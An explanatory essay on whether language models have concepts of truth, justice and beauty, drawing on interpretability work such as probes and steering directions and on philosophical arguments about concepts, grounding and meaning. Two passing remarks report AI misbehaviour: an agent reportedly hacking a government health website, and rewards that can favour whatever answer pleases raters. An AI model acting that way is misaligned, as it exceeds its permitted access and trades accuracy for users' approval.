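# Whether Language Models Have Concepts of Truth, Justice and Beauty

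## The claim and the systems it is about

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them whether a rumour is true, whether a will divides an estate fairly and whether a poem is any good. Many philosophers, psychologists and commentators think the models have no concept of truth, justice or beauty, however sensible their answers, because they only predict which words come next.

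The bluntest recent statements are about truth. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), by a philosopher at Masaryk University, tries to explain why models hallucinate, that is, present invented statements as fact. It says that a model "has no concept of truth and therefore no capacity to disregard it". The last few words respond to a comparison with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by people who do not care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores the difference between true and false but understands it, and the paper holds that a model lacks this understanding. The paper starts from a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who told Richard Dawkins in June 2025 that in a neural network "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". His example was the proposition that the capital of France is Paris.

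Burton (2025), a psychiatrist and philosopher, concedes much more about beauty in *Why Computers Could Never Experience Beauty*. Burton allows that a computer might learn which patterns people call beautiful, predict their preferences and even generate a poem that moves them, but maintains that "recognising, predicting, or even producing beauty is not the same as experiencing it".

These two writers would probably agree with each other's conclusions, but they disagree about language models. One denies that anything in a model represents a true or false statement. The other is willing to grant that a model has recognition but denies that it has experience.

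### Three claims in one sentence

"It has no concept of truth" can mean at least three things, and a finding that refutes one may not refute the others.

Pinker's remark is a version of what can be called the no-state claim, that nothing inside a model tracks whether a statement is true, an arrangement just or a thing beautiful. An internal state here is a list of numbers that the model computes partway through processing a text. *Language Without Propositions* argues that models represent meaning at the level of words and word fragments, while only whole statements can be true or false. It distinguishes this problem from the more familiar complaint that the training text mixes truths with falsehoods and does not mark which are which. Cleaning up the text would fix the mixing but would not make models represent whole statements.

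An internal state would count against the no-state claim if it separated true statements from false ones on subjects and in wordings that the researchers did not use to find it. The test has to include statements that are familiar but false, or true but unfamiliar. *Language Without Propositions* notes that the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains appears in text more often than its correction. A state that tracked only familiarity would therefore classify the myth as true. In similar tests for justice and beauty, social approval is likely to be mistaken for justice, and popularity for beauty.

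Someone can accept that a model has the internal state and still deny that it has the concept. According to this no-concept claim, the state is too narrow or too dependent on familiar phrasing to do what a concept does, though philosophers disagree about how much a concept must do. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a similar sceptical position in the wider debate about what models can do. Sceptics hold that models handle new cases only when these sufficiently resemble the training examples, and they cite models that succeed at a task but fail once it is reworded. Evidence against the no-concept claim would therefore need to show that a model uses the same state to sort unfamiliar cases and to draw conclusions from the sorting, and that the results survive rewording. Millière and Buckner also warn that a model can pass a test because the test items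 were in its training text, or fail one for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A single striking success or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has that ability.

Burton makes a no-care claim, that a model may have the concept but neither understands nor cares about what the concept names. Vallor (2024), writing from the field of ethics, takes a similar position in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. Vallor writes that "an AI tool is dark inside" and that models can answer questions and paint pretty pictures but lack consciousness, feeling, empathy and moral intelligence.

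It is harder to say what would count against this claim. A model would show one outward sign of caring if it kept to a true answer when a user's approval or a reward favoured a different one, and another if it divided things fairly when nobody had mentioned fairness. There is no agreed test for feeling, and a model's statement that a sonnet moved it is weak evidence because its training text is full of people saying the same thing. Experiments cannot test one of Burton's two reasons, the Kantian doctrine that human beings, unlike computers, belong both to the world of cause and effect and to a world of freedom. The other reason, that a computer is always directed towards an end and has no desire to stop and admire the view, is at least a claim about how machines work.

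Popular writing tends to conflate all of this. In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis objects that words such as "thinks", "reasons" and "hallucinates" imply capacities that no machine has demonstrated. He would rather call a hallucination an "unsupported output" and a goal a "success condition". His caution is reasonable, but changing the vocabulary can't settle whether machines have these capacities. A false answer is an "unsupported output" whether or not some internal state had marked it as false, and finding out whether one had requires looking at what the system computes.

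### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model then computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the example that Millière and Buckner use, a model might give its highest probability to "be".

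During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and calculates a penalty called the loss. The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections in the network, to reduce the loss. It repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To generate text, the model computes the probabilities, the software picks a likely token (usually with a little randomness) and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

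The model turns tokens into probabilities through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. Each layer revises the list based on the surrounding text, mainly through a mechanism called attention, which mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to "it". A token's list at a given layer is called an internal state, or activation. In a large model, it contains thousands of numbers, and no programmer assigned a meaning to any of them.

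A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. They train it further on examples of good conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours answers the developers consider helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training makes it harder to tell where a model's judgments about truth, justice and beauty come from. If a post-trained model calls an unequal division of an estate unfair, the verdict may come from the text it learned to predict or from the preferences of the people who ranked its answers. An internal state that researchers find in a base model, by contrast, can only have come from the text.

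Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and cannot have more sophisticated abilities. Anyone who reasons this way overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not prove that models have such abilities, and Millière and Buckner accept that training data and objectives plausibly limit what a model can represent. They hold that one usually has to examine the trained model to find out.

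"Predicts text" is also a less complete description than it once was. Current models accept images, which software typically cuts into patches and converts into lists of numbers that pass through the layers alongside the tokens. They also use tools by writing a command, which another program runs, returning the result as further input. Lewis wrote his article in spiked in response to a report that an OpenAI agent, a model using tools in this way, had hacked an Australian government health website.

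Developers also train models on rewards. For example, a model makes many attempts at a piece of code, a checking program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. *Language Without Propositions* relies on the claim that training optimises for plausibility and fluency. That is a fair account of the first stage, but code that passes its tests has met a standard other than plausibility. However, a reward can just as easily favour whatever answer pleases the person rating it.

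### Reading and changing an internal state

Researchers who want to know whether a model's internal states register that a film review is favourable usually start from a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that many researchers suspect features such as sentiment or emotion occupy a simple, low-dimensional structure in the space of internal states. In the simplest case, this structure is a direction, a line through the space along which the property appears to vary.

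The easiest way to find one is to subtract averages. The researcher runs favourable and unfavourable reviews through the model, records the internal states at a chosen layer and token, and computes

v = (average state for favourable reviews) − (average state for unfavourable reviews).

Suppose a toy model's states have only two numbers. If the favourable reviews average (5, 2) and the unfavourable ones (1, 4), then v is (4, −2). To score a new review, we multiply each number in its state by the matching number in v and add the results. A review with the state (4, 3) scores 16 − 6 = 10, and one with the state (2, 4) scores 8 − 8 = 0, so the first looks more favourable.

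Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with small models that are now well out of date. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with pleasant words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or unpleasant ones such as "horrible" and "hated". They also used the direction they found to track how the score changed across layers. In phrases like "Don't doubt it", the score at "doubt" started out negative and turned positive some layers later, once the model had processed the negation. Across 27 examples of negation, the score flipped in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how they found the direction.

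A second way to get a score is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each number in the state to best separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) contrasts the first method, which compares averages, with the probe, which adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. The two methods can produce nearly the same direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, Tigges and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.99 between the two directions, on a scale where 1 means identical.

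Researchers often report how well such scores work as an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the fraction of all possible pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable review in which the favourable one scores higher. Suppose three favourable reviews score 9, 7 and 4, and three unfavourable ones score 5, 2 and 1. The favourable review scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except the one that pairs 4 with 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards, so reversing the sign of the score would make it perfect.

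A high AUROC shows that the model's internal states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers steer the model by multiplying the direction v by a strength α and adding the result to the state h as the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv. If the model uses this direction, its output should shift in the predicted way. Tigges and colleagues started with a glowing review ("I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it") and steered the states towards the unfavourable end of the direction. Stronger steering made the continuations more negative, while the text stayed largely coherent.

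In a related test, the team removed the sentiment direction while a model classified sentences from real film reviews, and the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. They also swapped the values along a single direction between favourable and unfavourable texts. When they used the direction found by subtracting averages, the swap reversed the model's verdict on 82 percent of the template reviews but only 17 percent of phrases from real ones. Swapping along another direction, tuned specifically for its effect on the model's output, reversed the verdict on 54 percent of the real phrases. How much a direction appears to control therefore depends on the method and the examples used, as well as on the model.

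## What it takes to have a concept

Anyone who says that a language model has no concept of justice needs to say what the model is missing. Philosophers disagree about what having a concept requires, partly because they disagree about what a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. On this view, the concept of a cat is an item in the mind that stands for cats and forms part of thoughts about them. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein hold that concepts are abilities, so having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. Others hold that concepts are abstract meanings that a thinker can grasp.

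If concepts are abilities, a model that behaves well enough has them, but if they are representations, good behaviour is only evidence of them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate a similar disagreement about understanding with two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. The other computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76 percent right because it ignores air resistance. A researcher who equates understanding with test scores will prefer the table, while one who cares about how the program works will prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time. Someone who holds the ability view can also favour the formula, by testing both programs on times that the table does not list.

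### Sorting cases and drawing conclusions

The least controversial requirement is that someone with a concept can usually tell what falls under it. In *Concepts* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea explains that sorting things matters because it lets us use what we already know. Once we recognise something as a bird, we can expect that it may fly off. But being able to sort things is not enough for having a concept. English speakers can hear the sharp difference between "r" and "l" without having any representation of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought.

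Language models are good at sorting things into categories. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that models have internal states that work much like concepts. Their main example is a direction researchers found in the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The states score high on this direction when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, even in a phrase such as "the colored bridge in SF". They also score high when the bridge is mentioned in other languages or shown in pictures. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks produce at most weak scores, so the direction does not just stand for bridges or famous sights. The same researchers found millions of other directions, including one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries and even wormholes.

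Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested thousands of concepts of everyday objects. They gave Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It gave the exact word 80 percent of the time after seeing one example and 89 percent after 24. They also measured how similar the model's internal states were for different concepts. These measurements had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of similarity, against 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. When people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out, the model's states predicted their choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. So a model can learn much of how people group objects from text. But people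 agree less about what is just or beautiful than about what a moon is.

A smoke alarm also sorts, but it infers nothing from the presence of smoke, which is why having a concept requires inference as well. The clearest case is the word "and". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a symbol means "and" because of its role in reasoning. Someone who accepts that the day is cold and wet, but won't accept that it is cold, does not mean *and* by the word. For other concepts, it is harder to say which inferences are required. Shea cites evidence that a child properly grasps division only after understanding that repeatedly dividing a quantity never reduces it to zero. For justice, a plausible candidate is consistency between people. If paying Ann less than Bob for the same work is unjust, then paying Bob less than Ann is also unjust, unless there is a relevant difference between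 them.

This requirement suits models, because text is full of people drawing conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that concepts such as justice, prime number and quark are not directly grounded in perception, and that text can teach the relations between concepts that give such words their meaning. Whether the words then refer to anything is a separate question. Millière and Buckner list several problems with defining concepts by their inferences. If every inference counts, two people who disagree about anything may not share a single concept. It is also unclear whether a model draws inferences or only reproduces the statistical patterns left in text by other people's inferences.

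Experiments on syllogisms bear on that last doubt. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that models form a mechanism for such arguments that works on any subject, but that conflicting factual knowledge elsewhere in the model can override it. People similarly tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion. Sometimes reasoning badly about a believable falsehood therefore does not by itself show that a model fails the inference requirement.

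### Recombining concepts

Someone who can think that the verdict is unjust, and that the umpire is tired, should also be able to think that the umpire is unjust. In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans formulated this as a principle called the generality constraint. A thinker who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any *b* they can think about. The constraint rests on the idea that thoughts have parts. If a creature could register that one particular verdict was unjust but could not use the notion of injustice in any other thought, there would be little reason to credit it with a separate concept of injustice.

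Taken literally, the constraint appears to require that anyone who can think "two is prime" can also think "Caesar is prime", and it isn't clear that there is any such thought. Clapp and Duhau (2011) point out in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* that Evans excluded combinations in which the property is of the wrong kind for the subject, and conceded that the constraint was "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". They show that the constraint's strength depends on three choices: what it means to be able to have a thought, what it takes to entertain one, and how many recombinations the thinker must manage. The constraint is implausible and perhaps incoherent if all three are strict, and close to trivial if all three are lax. *The generality of particular thought* also rejects a strong version and defends a weaker one.

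Millière and Buckner report that in early experiments, small models trained on artificial data were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures but failed almost completely when the structures were new, for instance when phrases were nested more deeply than in training. Researchers later traced some of these failures to quirks in how the tests encoded the answers, and the models did much better once those quirks were removed.

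A current chatbot will discuss an unjust umpire or an unjust thermostat, but fluent new sentences are weak evidence of recombination inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe more direct evidence from research on how models track which property belongs to which thing. On some tasks, a model links an item to its attribute by adding the same numerical tag to its internal states for both. A mechanism like this can join any item to any attribute, which is roughly what a weak version of the constraint requires.

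### Being able to get it wrong

A concept can be used correctly or incorrectly, and which it is does not depend on how things seem to the person using it. If an arrangement were unjust whenever someone called it unjust, we would learn only about the speaker from their use of the word.

Philosophers often test accounts of this difference using the example of a frog. Millière and Buckner describe a state in a frog's nervous system that is caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. The usual solution appeals to function. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then its function is to detect flies, and a response to a bee is an error.

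Beckmann and Queloz think that models can make errors in this sense. Training keeps the internal states that help a model succeed, so it can give those states functions, somewhat as evolution does. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers set Claude's Golden Gate Bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, and if the direction's function is to represent the bridge, the answer was a misapplication. Some philosophers require only that other people can judge a use correct or incorrect. Models easily meet that standard, but so do simple devices such as clocks, which people can judge to be right or wrong.

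The problem raised by the frog also applies to justice. A state that became useful in training because it helped predict where people write "unjust" might have the function of detecting injustice, or only of detecting what people condemn. If its function is only to detect what people condemn, it would be working properly whenever it classified a fair but unpopular decision as unjust.

### What a system is for

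In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used the same idea about functions to argue that whether a system can share our concepts depends on what the system is for. To have the concept of a rash, his main example, a system needs internal states that represent rashes, and a state can do that only if its function is to carry information about them. The parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. The function of GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, was to continue text in a likely way. This required information about words, so Butlin concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "rash" but not a rash. A chatbot designed to diagnose patients would be different, even if it too received and produced only text, because the success of its advice would depend on the state of the patient's skin.

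GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions correctly, but Butlin argued that this need not show that it represented more than words, since it might do so by tracking which sentences are common. That would also explain why such a model repeats popular misconceptions. Butlin also held that functions come from the purposes that shaped a thing, so using a text predictor to answer trivia does not give it a new function, just as opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver does not make the screwdriver a tin-opener.

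The step from the whole system to its parts is open to question. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small model that researchers trained only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello. From its internal states, the researchers could read whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held a disc belonging to the player whose turn it was, or held an opponent's disc. When they altered the state for a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Training the model to continue text had thus produced states that tracked a board, presumably because tracking it improved the model's predictions. On a theory that derives function from selection, those states are plausibly about the board. Butlin could reply that the written moves completely determine an Othello position, whereas no text determines whether a patient has a rash. Beckmann and Queloz also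 warn against drawing broad conclusions from a closed game, and note that the model seemed to rely less on its board in the last few moves.

Pure text predictors have become unusual since 2021, and almost everyone who uses a language model now uses a post-trained one. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's argument that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. Rewarding models for working code goes further, because their success then depends on the state of a program as well as on what people would probably write next. Butlin has since argued that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help achieve a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think many agents built on language models arguably meet this standard, though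 most still get their goals from designers.

On Butlin's own principles, then, many current systems could have concepts of things outside text, but the argument has to be made separately for each concept. Training that rewards accurate answers favors, to some degree, states that track what is true, and training on software repair favors states that track files and error messages. Neither kind of training gives a model's states the function of tracking justice or beauty. The relevant training for those concepts comes mostly from people's ratings, and a state shaped by ratings may have the function of tracking what raters approve of or like.

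### Perception, feeling and action

The concepts we use in abstract reasoning also connect to what we see, feel and do. Fisher gives the example of lavender in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on a book by Shea. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, a person can infer that some plants are purple. When deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door, the same person can picture it there, imagine the hum of bees each morning and remember that it grows best in a south-facing spot. Shea calls concepts "plug and play devices" because they plug into the systems for vision, movement and emotion, which the thinker can then use to play out a situation. Fisher treats this "plug-and-playability" as a requirement because it lets information pass from imagination to a decision without the thinker having to put it all into sentences first.

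Fisher argues that models fail the test because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they cannot simulate doing so, and because they appear to generate each answer afresh instead of recalling stored knowledge about the plant. In a comment on Fisher's essay, Navneet Chopra distinguished "thin" concepts from "thick" ones. Someone who grew up far from the coast has a thin concept of the sea, and a fisherman has a thick one. Chopra denied that models understand anything, but the distinction suggests that this requirement can be met to different degrees. Few people would say that someone raised inland has no concept of the sea.

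In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agreed with Fisher that current chatbots do not think in the way the book describes, and called this a deep difference from people. But Shea did not accept that plug-and-play is necessary for having a concept. "Concept" is a theoretical term, and researchers can define it in different ways as long as they say what each definition explains. A narrower definition that required only general-purpose combination would cover young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. However, having concepts in this narrower sense would not bring the powerful kind of imaginative reasoning that Shea thinks people have.

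Shea also questioned how completely models fail. A model that learns from text which colours resemble each other may already have something like a sensory system in which it could run simulations. Shea added that a model linked to a robot's controls might count as using knowledge of movement. Fisher's description of systems that process only linguistic form no longer fits models that accept images, though it is still unclear whether they combine images and words into a single imagined scene. There is also evidence against a strict requirement even for people. Shea's encyclopedia entry cites patients who have lost the motor abilities that normally accompany the concept of a hammer but can still name a picture of one and say what it is for.

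### People who have part of a concept

Most human concepts fall short of at least one of these requirements. Imagine a four-year-old who says "unfair" when her brother gets the bigger slice of cake. She may overlook cases in her own favour, so her sorting is lopsided. She may not infer that a bigger slice for her would be unfair to him. She recombines well, and can call a game, a teacher or a bedtime unfair. Her parents can tell her that she is wrong because it is her brother's birthday. She also feels and acts on the unfairness, getting furious and reaching for the cake. Most people would say that she has a concept of fairness and is still learning what follows from it.

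Someone blind from birth can infer that scarlet things are red and that nothing is red and green all over, can combine "red" with any suitable noun, and can be wrong about the colour of a particular car, but cannot sort things by sight or picture red. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, earned a degree and wrote books, and it would be strange to say that she did not understand the English word "red". Some philosophers think there is a second concept of red that only people who have seen the colour can have. Even if they are right, the concept that blind people use is good enough for conversation.

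In a famous case of Tyler Burge's, a layperson thinks that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he misclassifies the pain in his thigh and draws a false conclusion. His main difficulty is with the facts, since he can still combine the concept with others and feel the pain in his leg. Shea and many other philosophers say that he has the same concept of arthritis as his doctor but a different conception, meaning a different body of beliefs about what falls under it. This explains why he is mistaken about arthritis, instead of being right about some other condition that he calls by the same name. On one influential account, he shares the doctor's concept because he defers to experts. He means by "arthritis" whatever they mean, and will change how he uses the word when they correct him.

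Butlin thought that a chatbot could defer as well. It might call a drawing in marker pen a tattoo, then stop when the user corrects it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that deference can make up for a model's lack of intentions. Even without that objection, deference helps less with justice and beauty, because there is no equivalent of the doctor to defer to. A model that changed its view of what is just whenever a user objected would not be deferring to anyone who knew better.

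These cases show that failing one requirement isn't enough to rule out a model's having a concept. They don't show that a model deserves the same benefit of the doubt as a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why we trust people on slight evidence. If someone defines a haiku correctly, we assume they can also recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, in which case a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it has the concept. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) makes the related claim that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

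The requirements, with the main disputes about them, are:

- Sorting: telling what falls under the concept from what does not. Few philosophers dispute this, though a thinker may make many mistakes and need not sort by perception.
- Inference: drawing at least some of the right conclusions. Philosophers dispute which conclusions are compulsory, and cases like the arthritis patient's suggest that a thinker can miss important ones.
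- Recombination: using the concept in new thoughts. A weak version is widely accepted, and the strong version is disputed even for people.
- Correctness: being able to apply the concept wrongly. This is widely accepted, but philosophers dispute whether the standard comes from a state's function or from other people's judgement.
- A function that concerns the thing itself: Butlin's condition. It is disputed, as is the claim that predicting text can never meet it.
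- Connection to perception, feeling and action: the most disputed. Fisher treats it as necessary, and Shea does not.

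## Whether predicting text can give words a meaning

A thinker can apply a concept wrongly only if the concept is about something. Some critics think language models fail at this point, because predicting text could never connect a model's words or internal states to anything outside the text. Philosophers call that connection grounding. In steps, the argument is:

1. A language model learns only from the form of text, meaning which marks appear and in what order.
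2. Form alone does not settle what words are about.
3. A system whose words and internal states are not about anything has no concepts.
4. So a language model has no concepts, including those of truth, justice and beauty.

The argument also depends on the assumption that if a model's learning does not determine what its words are about, nothing else does. Several defenders of language models reject this assumption without disputing the numbered premises.

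### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known illustration is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is very good at noticing which signals follow which. Once it can predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. A may not notice during small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller argue that even if it learned to use "coconut" exactly as the islanders do, it would not know what the word means. They conclude that a system could not, even in principle, learn what words mean from form alone.

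The bear example is meant to show that a system trained on form will fail when it has to deal with something new. This prediction has done badly for language models. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, because they were trained on far more text than one pair of islanders' small talk, including plenty about bears. The coconut example is meant to illustrate a different claim, that even a system that used words perfectly would lack their meaning. Good advice can't refute that claim, so it needs support from an argument, which premise 2 is supposed to provide.

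Premise 1 describes the octopus and a base model trained only on text. It is false of most systems people now use, which also learn from images, ratings and the results of running programs. A sceptic can reply that an image reaches the model as a list of numbers and is therefore just more form, but would then have to explain why the signals the eye sends to the brain are different.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, applies the point about access directly to truth. Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can check his answer against a standard outside himself by consulting a map, asking someone who knows or arguing the matter out. Shanahan writes that the bare model has "no notion of truth or falsehood", since it cannot do with those concepts what people do with them. It may register that "Burundi"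 is likely to come next, but only in the way it registers that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", a phrase that states no fact for anyone to know.

Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the whole system built around it and does not rule out that some system could have beliefs. The argument was about a simple question-answering program from 2022. A chatbot that checks a map and corrects its answer has at least part of what that program lacked.

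The paper makes the stronger claim that the bare model's mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether the text it predicts is true. Its reason is that the model only works out which words are likely to follow. This argument has the form that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider a sceptic who tries to repair such arguments by adding that prediction explains everything a model does. They reply that this addition already assumes the model has no understanding to explain.

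### One diary, two climates

Nissani (2025) defends premise 2 more formally in *Large Language Models Understanding*. Nissani argues that two different worlds could produce text with the same statistics, so a model that learned only the statistics could not identify which world the text was about.

Suppose the diaries of a people in a valley contain 100 sentences, built from four words. "Lum ta" appears 60 times, "nox ko" 30 times and "nox ta" 10 times. A model trained on the diaries learns that "ta" always follows "lum", while "nox" is followed by "ko" with a probability of 0.75 and by "ta" with a probability of 0.25. Now suppose that a people on a distant plateau write exactly the same sentences in the same proportions, but use the words differently:

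| Word | In the valley | On the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| lum | day | night |
| nox | night | day |
| ta | warm | cold |
| ko | cold | warm |

Days in the valley are always warm and nights are mostly cold, while on the plateau nights are always cold and days are mostly warm. Both climates are possible, and both sets of diaries are accurate. A model would learn the same probabilities from either set, and it couldn't tell from those probabilities whether "lum" means day or night.

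Nissani's own version is more extreme. It simplifies a language to a pairing of each concept in a set K with one word in a vocabulary W. A speaker learns the concepts, the words and the pairing, but a model learns only the probability of each word in each context, Pr(word | context). Nissani then imagines two communities, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, that share no concepts but have the same number of them, use the same words and produce nearly the same table of probabilities. Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from any concepts.

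It is easy to invent a second world when only four words are involved. Nissani defends the general case with the principle that what exists is possible, so if one community's text has a certain table of probabilities, another's could too. But the fact that our world produced a table doesn't show that a world with entirely different contents could have produced the same one. If the diaries also mention the sun, lamps and sleep, the plateau needs something that appears by night and has the role of the sun, and its people must light lamps by day. To match the table for a library that includes physics textbooks and railway timetables, the second world would have to share most of the structure of ours. A model could then learn a great deal about how things are related, even if it could not tell which things they were.

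Evidence about real languages suggests that their labels are hard to swap. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, draws on experiments that represented the words of two languages as points in space, using separate bodies of text. The two arrangements were similar enough for a program to line them up without a dictionary and work out which words translate each other. This would not have worked if many mismatched pairings had fitted equally well. Similar methods can match words with representations of images. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference, because it links words to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. Nissani could still object that two representations might match each other and both be of something other than the actual world.

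But the ambiguity argument, taken strictly, also applies to people, since two different worlds could in principle send a brain the same nerve signals. Nissani answers that people learn concepts along with words, whereas a set of concepts is "evidently missing" from current models. But whether models have concepts is the question in dispute, and the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude and the similarity measurements by Xu and colleagues are evidence that models form something like them.

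### Whether meaning needs an intention

Another argument for the sceptical conclusion is based on what speakers intend. In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, and something has to tie the speaker to one language. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

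Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model has no such intentions, even implicit ones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal that can fly." They think there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. On their view, readers supply the meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence.

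One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word refers to. That is true only of the list that enters the first layer. In later layers, the model's internal state for "bat" after a question about mammals can differ from its state for "bat" in a cricket report. They describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, and a state specific to the animal that caused the model to write "bat" would meet much of that description. They could reply that the state represents only which tokens go together, because the model was trained only to predict tokens. But then their argument from intentions would depend on premise 2 and couldn't independently support it.

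They also describe the steps by which a model turns text into numbers and numbers into text, and find no intentions in the process. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea replies that a description of neurons firing contains no intentions either, even though people have them.

Green argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that even if models lack intentions, it does not follow that their words mean nothing, because what a speaker means is distinct from what words conventionally mean. If someone who knows no Swahili but can tell the noun from the verb utters "Mbwa anabweka", the words still mean that the dog barks. The speaker may even have said something true without knowing what it was. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shapes. Green thinks models are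 clearly like the speaker rather than the dust, since they are sensitive to grammar.

This is a good reply to the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but it gives little support to the claim that a model has concepts, because the person uttering the Swahili sentence doesn't know that it is about dogs.

### Words that come with a history

Most people who talk about Aristotle know him only through other people's words. On Saul Kripke's influential account, a name refers to whoever was first given it, through a chain of speakers who each intend to use it as the person they learned it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain and starts a new one.

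Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that models can join such chains without having intentions. People keep a name's reference constant by intending to, whereas a model does so because its developers designed it to keep using words as the training text uses them. The words in its output therefore refer to what they referred to in the text. If Koch is right, the octopus can refer to coconuts without having seen one.

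This also answers the puzzle about the diaries. A model trained in the valley uses "lum" for day, and a model with identical weights trained on the plateau uses it for night. The statistics fit both meanings, but the way the diary writers used the word settles which one it has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case as an objection. They argue that if English sentences had kept their form and frequencies but meant very different things, training would have produced the same model, so the model cannot be sensitive to what they mean. Someone who shares Koch's view can accept that the model would be the same but deny that its words would mean the same, because the people who wrote the training text would have meant different things by them.

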